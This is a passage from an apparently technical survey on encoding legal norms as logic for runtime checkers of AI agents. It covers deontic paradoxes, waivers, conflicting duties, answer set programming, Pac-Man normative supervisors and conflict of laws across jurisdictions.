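The two defaults can also give different answers when several instructions conflict. Suppose Karli forbids the agent to share her records and to contact her husband at work. Later she allows it to tell him her prescriptions, and to ring him at work. The agent proposes to ring him at work about a prescription. If the agent refuses by default, it needs a single permission that overrides both bans. The permission about prescriptions overrides only the ban on sharing records, and the permission to ring overrides only the ban on contact at work, so the agent must not call. If it permits by default, it is enough that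 each ban is overridden by the permission Karli gave as an exception to it, so the agent may call. Overriding the bans with separate permissions is the team defeat described earlier for defeasible logic. Olson and colleagues' proofs cover one permission against one prohibition, where the difference cannot arise.

Before applying any of these rules, the calculus turns every obligation into a permission. When Karli instructs the agent to tell her children about her health conditions, the calculus records only that the agent may tell them. This is enough for a guardrail, which only checks whether the agent may carry out a plan it has already chosen. But the duty is lost, so the calculus finds no violation if the agent never tells the children. If Karli later says that the agent no longer has to tell them, the calculus stores a second permission and nothing changes. Applied to the licence, the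 calculus would turn a commissioned evaluator's duty to publish into a permission to publish.

Olson and colleagues used SocialBot, a chat agent that runs on Microsoft Teams, to test the version that refuses by default. The test used people's tastes in food, drink and academic subjects instead of medical records. In each of 1,536 artificial dialogues, one user states two preferences and gives two instructions about sharing them, and another user then asks what the first one likes. SocialBot answered correctly every time.

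The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks, the correct answer is that SocialBot may not tell him, because neither instruction is broader than the other and so the ban wins. Many listeners would think Plato had just made an exception for juice. The perfect score shows that the program follows its rules through a conversation in simple English, but not that the rules match what people mean. Each dialogue had only two instructions, so the test also could not include a case like the call to Karli's husband.

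### "You may do A or B"

Laws and contracts often offer a choice. Von Wright observed that someone who hears "you may work or relax" normally has permission to work and also permission to relax. Logicians call this the free choice principle: from P(A or B), infer both P A and P B. Adding it to standard deontic logic has a disastrous result:

```
1. evaluate → (evaluate or publish)        theorem
2. P evaluate → P(evaluate or publish)     from 1, consequence rule
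3. P(evaluate or publish) → P publish      free choice
4. P evaluate → P publish                  from 2 and 3
```

The permission to evaluate the product now implies permission to publish the results, or to do anything else we put in place of "publish", so nothing can be forbidden. The problem starts in line 2, which adds an arbitrary alternative, as Ross's paradox does.

Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, give up the consequence rule for strong permissions. This makes sense because a strong permission has to come from an explicit rule, and no rule mentions "evaluate or publish". But *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) warns that unrestricted free choice leads to the same explosion even without the consequence rule, because logical equivalence is enough. "Evaluate" is equivalent to "evaluate and publish, or evaluate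 and not publish", so with free choice, permission to evaluate yields permission to evaluate and publish.

Governatori and Rotolo therefore restrict the principle. If A is forbidden, permission to do "A or B" gives permission only for B. If neither is forbidden, it gives permission for each. In the licence, the ban on publishing also covers doing both evaluating and publishing, so that option is not permitted.

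In their example, an online clothes shop lets a customer whose item doesn't fit exchange it, or keep it and receive a small refund, but not both. Anyone who is permitted to exchange the item and does so must return it in its original packaging. Without free choice, the engine never derives a separate permission to exchange, so the packaging duty never arises. With unrestricted free choice, a customer who exchanges the item is both permitted and forbidden to take the refund. With the guard, the exchange rules out the refund, and the engine derives the permission to exchange and then the packaging duty.

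A runtime checker can avoid the problem by never storing a permission with "or" in it. The encoder writes one permission for each option, and a ban that comes into force once somebody has chosen. Section 504 of the US Copyright Act, for instance, lets a copyright owner elect statutory damages instead of actual damages and profits at any time before final judgment. In the notation of defeasible deontic logic:

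```
actual:     infringement ⇒ P recover-actual
elect:      infringement, before-judgment ⇒ P elect-statutory
statutory:  validly-elected ⇒ P recover-statutory
exclusion:  validly-elected ⇒ O not-recover-actual

exclusion > actual
```

Governatori and colleagues instead use an operator for ordered permissions, ⊙, and write the entitlement as "actual damages ⊙ statutory damages". Under their proof conditions, the engine can derive the later permission only after refuting the earlier one. An owner who may recover actual damages would then have no permission to recover statutory damages, although the section lets the owner choose between them. The operator suits a fallback that is permitted only when the law bars the preferred option.

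### Permission to comment on the results

Article 3 of the licence makes permission to comment on the evaluation depend on permission to publish the results:

```
no-comment:  ⇒ O not-comment
comment:     P publish ⇒ P comment

comment > no-comment
```

In a 2018 article on smart contracts, Governatori et al. apply this to a licensee who tweets about the evaluation. If she has published the results without approval, the engine refutes the permission to publish and discards the "comment" rule, so the ban on comments holds. The tweet breaches Article 3, and she loses the licence. If the licensor approved before she published and tweeted, the engine proves the permission to publish, then the permission to comment, and she keeps the licence. If the approval turns out to be forged, removing that fact and rerunning the engine cancels both permissions.

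The case of a commissioned evaluator without approval is harder to handle. In the logic described above, the duty to publish in Article 4 does not produce a strong permission, so the evaluator would have to both publish the results and keep silent about them. Batsakis and colleagues add a rule that permits commissioned evaluators to publish. This rule needs no priority over the ban on publishing, because the duty to publish already has priority over the ban, and in this logic any stronger rule in favour of an act can defend a permission to do it.

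The rules in the smart-contract article include neither this addition nor a priority between Article 4 and the ban, so the duty and the ban cancel each other and comments remain forbidden. But the article also encodes the licence in Solidity, a programming language for blockchains. That version allows a commissioned evaluator both to publish and to comment, so the two encodings give opposite verdicts on the same tweet.

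An encoder could also let a weak permission satisfy the condition in Article 3, an option that Governatori and colleagues mention. When the duty and the ban cancel each other out, publishing is weakly permitted, so the agent could comment. But then an unresolved conflict about publishing would decide whether the agent may comment. It is safer to require a strong permission and add the missing rule for commissioned evaluators.

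### Waiving a duty

A permission to do something lifts a ban on doing it. A waiver lifts a duty, so it amounts to a permission *not* to do something. The regulations on new drugs that Batsakis and colleagues encode contain an example. Manufacturers must report each adverse drug experience to the US Food and Drug Administration within 15 calendar days of first receiving the complaint, but the requirement is lifted if there is no reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. Leaving out the deadline:

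```
report:  adverse-experience ⇒ O report
waiver:  no-reasonable-possibility ⇒ P not-report

waiver > report
```

The manufacturer may still report the case, so encoding the waiver as a ban on reporting would wrongly block voluntary reports. Encoding it as a permission to report would leave the duty in force, because the two don't conflict, and the checker would record a violation when no report arrived.

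Refusing actions by default also causes a problem when a duty to report is waived. While the duty is in force, a sensible checker lets the agent file the report. Once the waiver applies, no rule requires or permits the report, so the checker refuses it. The encoder should therefore add a separate permission to report that holds whether or not the duty does.

A waiver matters mainly when the agent does nothing, so a check that runs only on proposed actions will never consult it. The software that tracks outstanding duties has to check for waivers instead. AgenticRei has a separate construct for waivers, called a dispensation, and one of its examples uses it to release an agent from filing a bank report. In the drug example, someone must first judge whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause. Until the facts include that judgement, the engine discards the waiver and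 the duty to report remains.

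## Obligations that cannot all be met

Without a waiver, an exception or a priority, an agent can have two duties and be able to fulfil only one of them.

In many conflicts between duties, one duty clearly takes priority. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, but your child is choking and you have to rush to the hospital. Everyone agrees that the child comes first, so a single line in a superiority relation resolves the conflict. Robaldo and Pozzato describe a conflict in which neither duty takes priority. One rule requires people to leave a building if there is danger inside, and another requires them to stay if there is danger outside. If a fire breaks out during a sandstorm, everybody in the building will break one of the rules.

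Robaldo and Pozzato distinguish such a conflict from a contradiction. An animal can't be both a dog and a cat, but both rules about the building can be in force at once, and the only consequence is that people violate one of them. Some conflicts also depend on physical circumstances. For example, drivers might have to pay £3 at a parking meter that accepts only cash after the government has banned cash payments. The two norms don't conflict on their face, so a checker can find the conflict only if its facts include how the meter works. Robaldo and Pozzato think a driver in this position should not be punished. A driver who runs the check before parking can avoid the conflict by parking elsewhere.

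### A commission without approval

Under the evaluation licence, a commissioned evaluator without approval breaks Article 2 by publishing the results and Article 4 by not publishing them. The licence gives neither article priority, so Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues (2023) had to add the priority for Article 4 in *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms*.

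A lawyer could argue for either article. If the licensor could veto publication, the evaluation would hardly be independent, which favours Article 4. But Article 3 has an explicit "unless" exception and Article 4 has none, which suggests that commissioned evaluators still need approval. Article 4 also doesn't specify who gives the commission. If the licensor does, the commission might itself count as approval, and the conflict would disappear.

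### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

In standard deontic logic (SDL), this one conflict is enough to make every action obligatory:

```
1. O publish                         Article 4
2. O not-publish                     Article 2
3. not-publish → (publish → wipe)    theorem
4. O(publish → wipe)                 from 2 and 3, consequence rule
5. O publish → O wipe                from 4, by K
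6. O wipe                            from 1 and 5
```

Here "wipe" means wiping the company's disks, but the derivation works for any other action, including leaving the disks alone. Line 3 is a theorem because, in ordinary logic, an if-then statement with a false condition is true. Philosophers call the result deontic explosion.

Removing axiom D from the logic does not help, because the derivation never uses it. Keeping D is worse, because line 1 then implies that there is no duty not to publish. This contradicts line 2, and from a contradiction the engine can prove any statement, including that the licensor has approved.

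A checker built on SDL would work normally until the first commissioned evaluation without approval, because only then do both articles apply. After that, its verdicts would depend on how the surrounding software puts the question:

- If the software asks whether an action is forbidden, the engine proves that it is. The agent can do nothing, not even email the licensor to ask for approval.
- If the software first asks whether an action is obligatory, and lets obligatory actions through, it approves everything.
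- If it asks for a list of outstanding duties, the list contains every action and its omission.

Logicians have developed conflict-tolerant logics to prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three families: one no longer combines separate duties into a duty to do both, another restricts the consequence rule, and the third changes ordinary logic so that a contradiction doesn't imply everything. All three also lose some harmless conclusions. Suppose you have promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. You also ought to visit Tom and, if you visit him, to give him a letter. You ought to give Tom the letter, since neither promise concerns him, but none of the three families can derive this. More recent "adaptive" logics suspend a principle only for the conflicting duties, so they keep the conclusion about the letter.

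Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) doesn't explode either, because a conflict between two norms leaves unrelated rules working. But without the test for support described earlier, it doesn't reveal the conflict. Robaldo and Pozzato raise a similar objection to most conflict-tolerant logics, which treat a conflict as an ordinary consistent statement and so don't alert the user to it. Robaldo and Pozzato's system labels each conflict explicitly, mainly so that legislators can find it and amend the law. An agent's checker needs the same label so that it can call a person when norms conflict.

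### When doing nothing is also a violation

Refusing a doubtful action is usually the cautious choice, but not for the commissioned evaluator, because an agent that never publishes violates Article 4. The ways to continue after such a conflict differ in how they treat inaction.

The engine can withhold both conclusions, as DDL does. A checker that refuses whatever the rules don't permit then blocks the publication, and the agent breaks Article 4 without any record of a duty to publish. A checker that allows whatever the rules don't forbid lets the agent break Article 2. In both cases, a closure rule meant for actions that no norm covers settles the conflict.

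The philosophers Bas van Fraassen and John Horty developed an approach that keeps the conflicting duties but separates them into sets, each containing as many duties as the agent can fulfil together. The evaluator has two sets, one with the duty to publish and one with the duty not to, and both contain all the licensee's unrelated duties. The duty to give Tom the letter would also appear in every set. The disadvantage is that the number of sets doubles with each independent conflict.

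The checker still needs a rule for which duties count. If it accepts every duty that appears in at least one set, it records the conflict accurately but gives the agent no guidance. If it accepts only what follows from every set, it drops both conflicting duties and keeps a duty to fulfil one or the other. *Moral conflict and its structure* (Brink, 1994) defends the second option for moral conflicts that have no solution. This option is useful for a rescue robot that must save two people but has time for only one, because it rules out doing nothing. It rules out nothing for the commissioned evaluator, since any agent will either publish or not publish.

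A checker can also choose the action with the least serious violation. This always produces an answer, and it treats inaction as an option with its own violations. But someone has to rank the violations by seriousness, because the licence doesn't rank them.

Finally, the checker can refer the case to a human. The agent does nothing while it waits, so referral isn't neutral either. This hardly matters for the evaluator, because Article 4 sets no deadline. The agent can still publish tomorrow, but it can't recall results once others have copied them. The human can also ask the licensor for approval, which would end the conflict. But a robot in a burning building can't wait for a reply. Referral therefore needs a provisional action, and choosing the least serious violation is a reasonable way to find one.

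### Dinner or hospital in answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) can compute the least serious violation. The programmer writes rules, and a solver finds the answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules and contain nothing unsupported. A hard constraint, written `:-`, eliminates every answer set that matches it. A weak constraint, written `:~` and ending with `[weight:level]`, adds a penalty instead. The solver compares total penalties at the highest level first and considers a lower level only to break a tie, so one violation at level 3 outweighs any number at level 2.

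Hatschka and colleagues use the same core for all their examples. For each action, the solver considers every combination of whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints eliminate any combination in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, the agent omits an obligatory action, or the agent does a forbidden one. Two weak constraints at level 1 add a penalty of one point for each obligation and each prohibition, so that the solver avoids unnecessary ones.

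Their version of the lunch example has a dinner with a friend and a child who needs to go to hospital. In substance, they add these lines to the core:

```
act(help).  act(meet).  Happens(emergency).

:~ -O(help), Happens(emergency).   [1:3]
:~ -O(meet).                       [1:2]
:- Do(help), Do(meet).
```

The minus sign means "not". The first weak constraint charges a point at level 3 if there is an emergency and helping the child is not obligatory. The second charges a point at level 2 if meeting the friend is not obligatory. The last line states that the agent can't do both. The main candidates have these costs:

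| Candidate | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must help the child, and does | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent must meet the friend, and does | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent has no duties | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The solver chooses the first. It can't make both actions obligatory, because the agent would then have to do both.

The optimal answer set contains no duty to meet the friend. The missed dinner appears only as the penalty point at level 2, so a checker that logs violations has to store the penalties as well as the conclusions. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) separates norms from conduct more sharply, stating obligations as constraints and leaving open whether the agent acts on them.

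For the cottage fence example discussed earlier, Hatschka and colleagues use one weak constraint for the ban on fences and another for the duty to make a fence white. Neither constraint applies if the cottage is by the sea.

The licence's conflict could look like this in their notation:

```
:~ -O(publish), commissioned.   [1:2]
:~ -F(publish), not approved.   [1:2]
```

With a commission and no approval, the solver finds two best answer sets. In one the agent must publish, and in the other it must not. Each has a penalty of one point at level 2 and one at level 1. A solver set to return only one best set may return either, so the verdict could depend on its search order. The checker should therefore request all the best sets and refer the action to a human if the verdict differs between them.

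### Whether every pair of duties is comparable

Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that levels and weights place all duties on one scale. This caused no trouble in their examples, but they accept that some sets of norms may have solutions that nobody can rank against each other.

Their method of assigning levels can rank one duty above another by accident. The encoder lists pairs of duties in which one is more important than the other. Duties that are not listed as more important than any other get level 2. The encoder sets these aside, gives level 3 to the duties that are now at the bottom, and so on. Suppose a lawyer records only that the ban on publishing results is more important than the ban on comments. The ban on comments gets level 2, and so does the duty to publish, which isn't in the list at all. The ban on publishing results gets level 3, so it prevails over the duty to publish,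 although nobody compared the two.

Giving two duties the same level and weight doesn't make them incomparable either, because a trivial difference can then decide between them. Suppose the two articles are tied, as in the program above, and another norm at the same level requires anyone who publishes results to credit the licensor. The answer set in which the agent publishes contains two duties, to publish and to give credit, so its penalty at level 1 is two points. The other answer set contains only the ban, so its penalty is one point. The solver picks the ban because it involves fewer norms, which is not a legal reason to prefer it. To prevent this, the checker should look for ties before it considers level 1.

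Weights require still finer judgements. Hatschka and colleagues give each minor duty a weight of *k* and a major duty 3*k* if three minor duties together matter as much as the major one, but a statute rarely provides a basis for such a ratio.

One reply to the objection is that any agent that acts in a conflict has in effect ranked the duties, so the ranking may as well be explicit. This is a good reason to use weights to choose a provisional action, but it doesn't make the weights part of the law. A rulebook should keep priorities that a lawyer has found in the law separate from weights that somebody made up for emergencies. Hatschka and colleagues also suggest exploring asprin, which extends the ASP solver clasp with more sophisticated ways of selecting answer sets.

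Their method also has trouble with duties to maintain a state of affairs. To keep a child dry, the agent must avoid pouring water on the child and also keep the child indoors if rain is coming, and the encoder has to anticipate each such danger. A duty to keep test results confidential raises the same problem.

### Two supervisors for Pac-Man

The available experiments on least-violation choice use the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man collects pellets in a maze and loses if one of the two ghosts catches him, but after eating a power pellet he can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. "Vegan" rules forbid him to eat either ghost, and "vegetarian" rules protect only the blue one.

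*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced the DDL supervisor mentioned earlier. It removes forbidden moves before the player, which has already learned to maximise its score, chooses one. Sometimes no move complies. If Pac-Man is trapped between two edible ghosts, even standing still can lead to a violation, because a ghost may walk into him.

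In that case the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It assumes in turn that each move is obligatory, and counts the norms the move would comply with and those it would violate. It subtracts the second count from the first and keeps the moves with the highest result, and the player's learned preferences break any tie. This calculation is fast, but it treats all norms as equally serious, so encoding one norm as two doubles its influence.

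The supervisor worked well in batches of 100 games. Without it, a player trained to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game and won 87% of games. Under the vegan rules, the player ate none and won 92%. Under the vegetarian rules, it still occasionally ate a blue ghost. The supervisor's violation reports showed four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. With an added norm to stay away from those places, the player ate no blue ghosts, but it won 87% of games instead of 94%. An agent working under the licence could likewise avoid its dilemma by getting approval before the licensee accepts a commission.

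Hatschka and colleagues replaced the DDL reasoner with their ASP encoding and the solver DLV. They trained the player on 250 games and tested it on 1,000. Their comparison gives these averages:

| Rules | Supervisor | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DDL | 90.7% | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 |
| Vegan | ASP | 91.2% | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 |
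| Vegetarian | DDL | 94.0% | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 |
| Vegetarian | ASP | 90.6% | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 |

They describe the ASP results as ethically preferable, but the evidence for this is thin. Under the vegan rules, the totals are about 43 ghosts against 31 in 1,000 games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The DDL scores and ghost counts for the vegetarian rules are identical to those Neufeld and colleagues published for 100 games, so that comparison is probably between 100 games and 1,000. If so, the total number of blue ghosts is one in each set of games. The difference in time is clearer, since the DDL version took about 50% longer.

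A third set of rules tests priorities more directly. The most serious rule, at level 3, is that Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost. At level 2, he must not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost, and he must pause for one move after eating any ghost. With the ASP supervisor, he ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones in 1,000 games, compared with 13 and 18 under the vegan rules. We would expect this if he chose the less serious violation when trapped, although the orange total also includes ghosts he was allowed to eat because he had already eaten one. The solver has no memory of earlier moves, so once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, the surrounding software has to supply that fact at every later step.

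These experiments used a small maze and a few norms, which the researchers could rank as they liked. They show that software can find a lesser violation during a game, but not that anyone can rank legal duties correctly.

The Vienna group behind both supervisors continued this work in a 2022 journal article, in which Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues set out to handle situations where compliance is impossible and apparent contradictions between norms. In the same year, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still called the efficient integration of defeasible deontic logics into learning agents an open problem. Other work moves the norms into training. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, adds violation counting to widen the range of norms an agent can learn from. Neufeld, Ciabattoni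 and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimise penalties for violations, and test them on exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations and obligations that involve time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis, combines learning and norms with formal argumentation, the study of which arguments survive objections.

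Training may reduce how often an agent proposes an illegal action, but it can't replace the runtime check. As Neufeld and colleagues pointed out in 2021, learning from rewards and penalties does not guarantee compliance or explain why an action complies, and even a small change in the norms requires retraining the agent.

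## Conflicts between jurisdictions

The conflicts described so far arose within one legal system. An agent on the internet can also break one country's law by obeying another's. Suppose the licensor of the evaluation licence is English, the licensee is Italian, and the agent posts the test results on a website with German readers. A legal check then has to answer three questions in order:

1. Jurisdiction: which courts or authorities could decide a dispute about the post?
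2. Applicable law: which country's law would they apply?
3. Content: what does that law require?

Private international law, or conflict of laws, is the branch of law that answers the first two questions. The answers can point to different countries. Dung and Sartor (2011), in *The Modular Logic of Private International Law*, describe an Italian pasta maker that fails to deliver to a British customer because bad weather held up its flour. The contract has a clause choosing US law. The customer sues in Italy, where the court has jurisdiction but must apply US law. The pasta maker therefore has to pay damages, although it would owe nothing under Italian law because the failure was not its fault.

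One action can also raise several legal questions, each with its own applicable law. In the EU, the law the parties chose normally governs whether the agent's post breaches the licence. Whether the post infringes the licensor's copyright depends on the law of each country where the licensor claims protection.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists facts that could link an AI system's action to a country, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the affected people live. It leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these facts. The choice can change the outcome of a case. In 2000 a Paris court applied French law to auctions of Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American website because the harm occurred in France, although the auctions were legal in the United States.

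Choice-of-law rules usually select one country's law for a contract. Regulatory laws, such as those on data protection, each specify when they apply, so several can apply at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) examines eight scenarios and finds that an agent's external effects, and never its internal design, determine which EU laws apply. The agent's provider therefore needs an inventory of the agent's actions, the data it touches, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A checker needs the same inventory to determine which laws apply.

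### Why one merged rulebook fails

Specificity, date and rank settle conflicts between norms only within a legal system, whereas countries treat each other's systems as equals, as Markovich points out in *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws*. A German statute from 2025, for example, does not repeal an Italian one from 2015. An encoder could still pool the norms of all the countries involved and rank them in a single superiority relation, but would lack the usual grounds for doing so.

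Any ranking of countries would also have to change from case to case. US law prevails over Italian law in the pasta maker's dispute only because of a clause in the contract. Without the clause, Italian law would normally apply.

Even a correct ranking can produce a result that exists in neither country. Suppose country A makes sellers liable for every late delivery but caps the damages. Country B makes them liable only if they were at fault, with no cap:

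```
A1:  late         ⇒ liable
A2:  liable       ⇒ capped damages
B1:  late, fault  ⇒ liable
B2:  liable       ⇒ full damages
```

Country B's law applies, so the encoder ranks both of its rules above both of country A's. A seller delivers late through no fault of its own. B1 does not apply because it requires fault, but A1 does apply and no rule opposes it, so the engine finds the seller liable. B2, which awards full damages, then overrides A2, which caps them, and the seller owes the full amount. The seller would owe a capped amount under A's law alone and nothing under B's. The engine has to exclude A's rules entirely, which a priority list cannot do.

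### A module for each legal system

Dung and Sartor keep the legal systems apart. They give each country five modules. A top module runs the procedure, and the other four contain the country's rules on jurisdiction, on which of its courts is competent, on the applicable law, and on everything else (its substantive law). The facts of the case have a module of their own. A rule in one module can put a question to another by means of a call. In simplified notation, Italy's top module contains this rule:

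```
decision(Case, Court, Outcome)  if
  call(Italy's jurisdiction rules + Case,    Italy has jurisdiction)
  call(Italy's competence rules + Case,      Court is competent)
  call(Italy's applicable-law rules + Case,  the law of Country applies)
  call(Country's substantive law + Case,     Outcome)
```

The third call sets the variable "Country". The engine uses a country's substantive law only after the procedure has selected that country, so it never applies other countries' norms, and nobody has to rank different countries' norms against each other.

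In Dung and Sartor's worked example, the British company Jones has supplied software to the Italian company Rossi, which has not paid. The contract sets compensation at €20,000 but does not specify which country's law applies. Jones sues in Bologna.

1. Italy has jurisdiction because Rossi is based there.
2. The Bologna court is competent because it covers Rossi's address.
3. The Italian module passes the question of applicable law to a module for the Rome Convention, the treaty on contracts in force at the time. Without a choice by the parties, the law of the most closely connected country applies. The Convention presumes that this is the home of the party that provides the characteristic service. Here that is Jones, so English law applies.
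4. English law, as they encode it, requires payment of the agreed sum in full. An Italian judge applying Italian law could have reduced it.

Lawyers disagreed about how easily other links could outweigh the presumption in step 3. English courts set it aside readily. A Dutch court followed it in 1992 and applied Dutch law, although nearly all the other links were to France. Dung and Sartor give each reading its own module and let a call succeed if the answer holds under at least one reading. This suits a lawyer exploring possible arguments. A runtime check should be stricter and permit an action only if it is lawful under every serious reading.

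A court asks these questions after somebody has sued, but a runtime check happens before any court is involved. The checker therefore has to run the procedure once for each country where somebody could bring a claim, and refer the action to a human if the outcomes differ. One encoded rule also fails when it is applied this early. Italian courts have jurisdiction over a defendant who takes part in the proceedings without objecting, but the encoded rule checks only that the defendant hasn't objected, and assumes this by default. Before a dispute nobody has objected, so the rule would give Italian courts jurisdiction over every action anywhere.

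*Arg-tuProlog*, by Calegari, Contissa and colleagues, implements the modular approach in working software. In their test case, a claimant sues Marius, who lives in Rome and has a business in Sofia, and the program reports that both the Italian and the Bulgarian courts have jurisdiction. The Bulgarian answer probably comes from an incomplete encoding, though two answers need not be an error, since claimants can often choose between courts. The EU's Brussels Regulation leaves jurisdiction to national rules mainly when the defendant lives outside the EU, but the program's module for the Regulation lacks this limit and applies the national rules of every member state. Under the Regulation, a claimant can sue a resident of Rome in Bulgaria only on grounds that it lists, such as a dispute about a branch there.

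### When one country's law refers to another's

The selected country has its own rules on applicable law, and these may refer the case to another country's law. Markovich describes the real case of Sándor Farkas, a Hungarian who moved to France, became a French citizen and died there, leaving a house in Hungary. His siblings in Hungary wanted the house, so the case came before a Hungarian notary. Hungarian law referred the inheritance to French law because Farkas was a French citizen. Under French law, however, the inheritance of a house is governed by the law of the place where it stands, so French law referred the case back to Hungarian law.

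Markovich represents an ordinary norm as a pair of a condition and an obligation, as in the input/output logic described earlier. A choice-of-law norm pairs a class of cases with an entire legal system. If the engine follows such norms without restriction, it can loop forever between the French and Hungarian legal systems.

van Berkel, Markovich and colleagues, in *Arguing About Choosing a Normative System*, prevent this by recording the chain of references. Each country has exactly one choice-of-law norm for a given case, and the chain ends when it reaches a country for the second time. A country may also limit the number of references, with an optional exception for a reference back to itself. Hungary's limit was one. The engine first derives a licence to apply French law. It then finds that French law refers back to Hungary, cancels the licence and applies Hungarian law, so the siblings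 inherit the house. For deaths since August 2015, an EU regulation normally selects the law of the country where the deceased lived, and the same facts would lead to French law.

They also model forum shopping, in which a claimant compares the likely results in several countries before deciding where to sue. An agent's checker can make the same comparison to find the court where the agent's principal would fare worst if sued.

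### Rules about rules

*Governing Governance* (2017) found no version of defeasible deontic logic in which norms govern other norms. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Private International Law*, have since added such rules to defeasible logic, though without operators for obligation and permission. They label each rule with its legal system and introduce meta-rules, whose conclusions can themselves be rules:

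```
r:  a in system 1  ⇒(system 2)  b in system 2
s:  p in system 3  ⇒  r
```

Meta-rule *s* makes rule *r* available in system 2 if *p* holds in system 3. Other meta-rules can conflict with *s*, and the engine resolves the conflict with a superiority relation. If *s* prevails, the engine adds *r* to system 2's rules and weighs it against the ordinary ones.

Meta-rules can express two exceptions to the use of foreign law that Dung and Sartor leave out. Rotolo and Sartor (2024), in *Logical Models for Private International Law*, explain that some domestic rules are mandatory and apply regardless of which foreign law the choice-of-law rules select. A court also refuses to apply foreign law if the result would violate its own country's public policy. An encoder can write one meta-rule that imports the foreign norm and a stronger one that blocks it in these cases.

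Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed grows at most with the square of the rulebook's size, but they report no measurements. Their main example shows how easily a priority between systems can be left out. Rules from systems 1 and 3 support a conclusion, and a rule from system 2 opposes it. The opposing rule is stronger than system 3's rule but not system 1's. Governatori and colleagues conclude that the opposing rule wins, but under the standard proof procedure neither side should win, because system 1's rule is unbeaten.

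After choosing which country's law applies, a court must still interpret it. Rotolo and Sartor discuss a paternity case in Italy under the law of Cameroon, which sets a deadline of two years from the end of the father's *entretien* (support) of the child. The Italian judge has to decide what counts as *entretien*, and may reach different answers using Cameroonian and Italian methods of interpretation. Language models could help here, but the evidence is narrow. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) presents a checker for plans to move personal data between jurisdictions. All 200 of its test cases concern one article of Japanese law, so the applicable law is already settled in each case.

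Other rules about rules connect higher and lower levels of law. *Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking* (King, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) models a chain in which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights governs an EU directive on data retention, which governs British regulations. The directive required member states to make telephone and internet companies store records of people's communications for between 6 and 24 months, and the British regulations set a period within that range.

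Higher-level norms are more abstract, so King and colleagues link the levels with constitutive rules, such as one under which storing someone's communications records without consent counts as unfair data processing. The Charter forbids unfair processing, so the engine classifies the directive as violating it. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014, but on the ground that it interfered with privacy more than was necessary. The engine's argument for the same result is weaker, because the Charter also allows data processing on a legal basis other than consent.

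### A 14-year-old's consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a rule about rules. Under Article 8, if an online service offered directly to children relies on consent to process their data, a child's own consent is valid from the age of 16. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise it. Member states may set a lower age by law, but not below 13. With a meta-rule, this becomes:

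```
general:  age ≥ 16  ⇒(EU)  consent-valid
opening:  state-sets-age-n, 13 ≤ n < 16
            ⇒  (lower:  age ≥ n  ⇒(state)  consent-valid)
```

| Country | Age in national law | Consent of a 14-year-old | Consent of a 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 14 | valid | valid |
| France | 15 | needs a parent | valid |
| Germany | none, so 16 applies | needs a parent | needs a parent |

The GDPR lets member states lower the age at which children can consent to online services processing their data from 16 to as low as 13. A merged rulebook therefore needs no priority between the Austrian and German rules, even though they appear to contradict each other. If a member state set the age at 12, the meta-rule that permits lower ages would not apply and the limit would stay at 16.

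The engine still has to determine which country's age limit applies. The Irish data protection authority is the main supervisor of a company with its main establishment in Ireland, but that doesn't determine whether the Irish limit of 16 or the Austrian limit of 14 applies to a child in Vienna. The GDPR has no rule for choosing between national age limits, and national laws use different tests. France applies its own limit to people who live in France, wherever the company is. The Dutch data protection act covers companies established in the Netherlands, which has kept the limit at 16. If a 15-year-old in France signs up with a Dutch company, both countries' laws apply by their own terms. The checker should then report that the applicable limit is uncertain or ask for a parent's authorisation.

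### A US order for data held in the EU

Suppose a US cloud company stores a German customer's emails in Frankfurt. A US court issues a warrant for them, and the AI agent that handles legal requests to the company proposes to send the emails to the prosecutor.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider must disclose data in its possession, custody or control even if it stores them abroad. The Act lets the provider challenge an order that would force it to break foreign law, but only if the foreign government has a special agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, while negotiations with the EU had not produced one by 2025. US courts can still consider foreign interests under older case law, but the duty to disclose remains in force until a court lifts the order.

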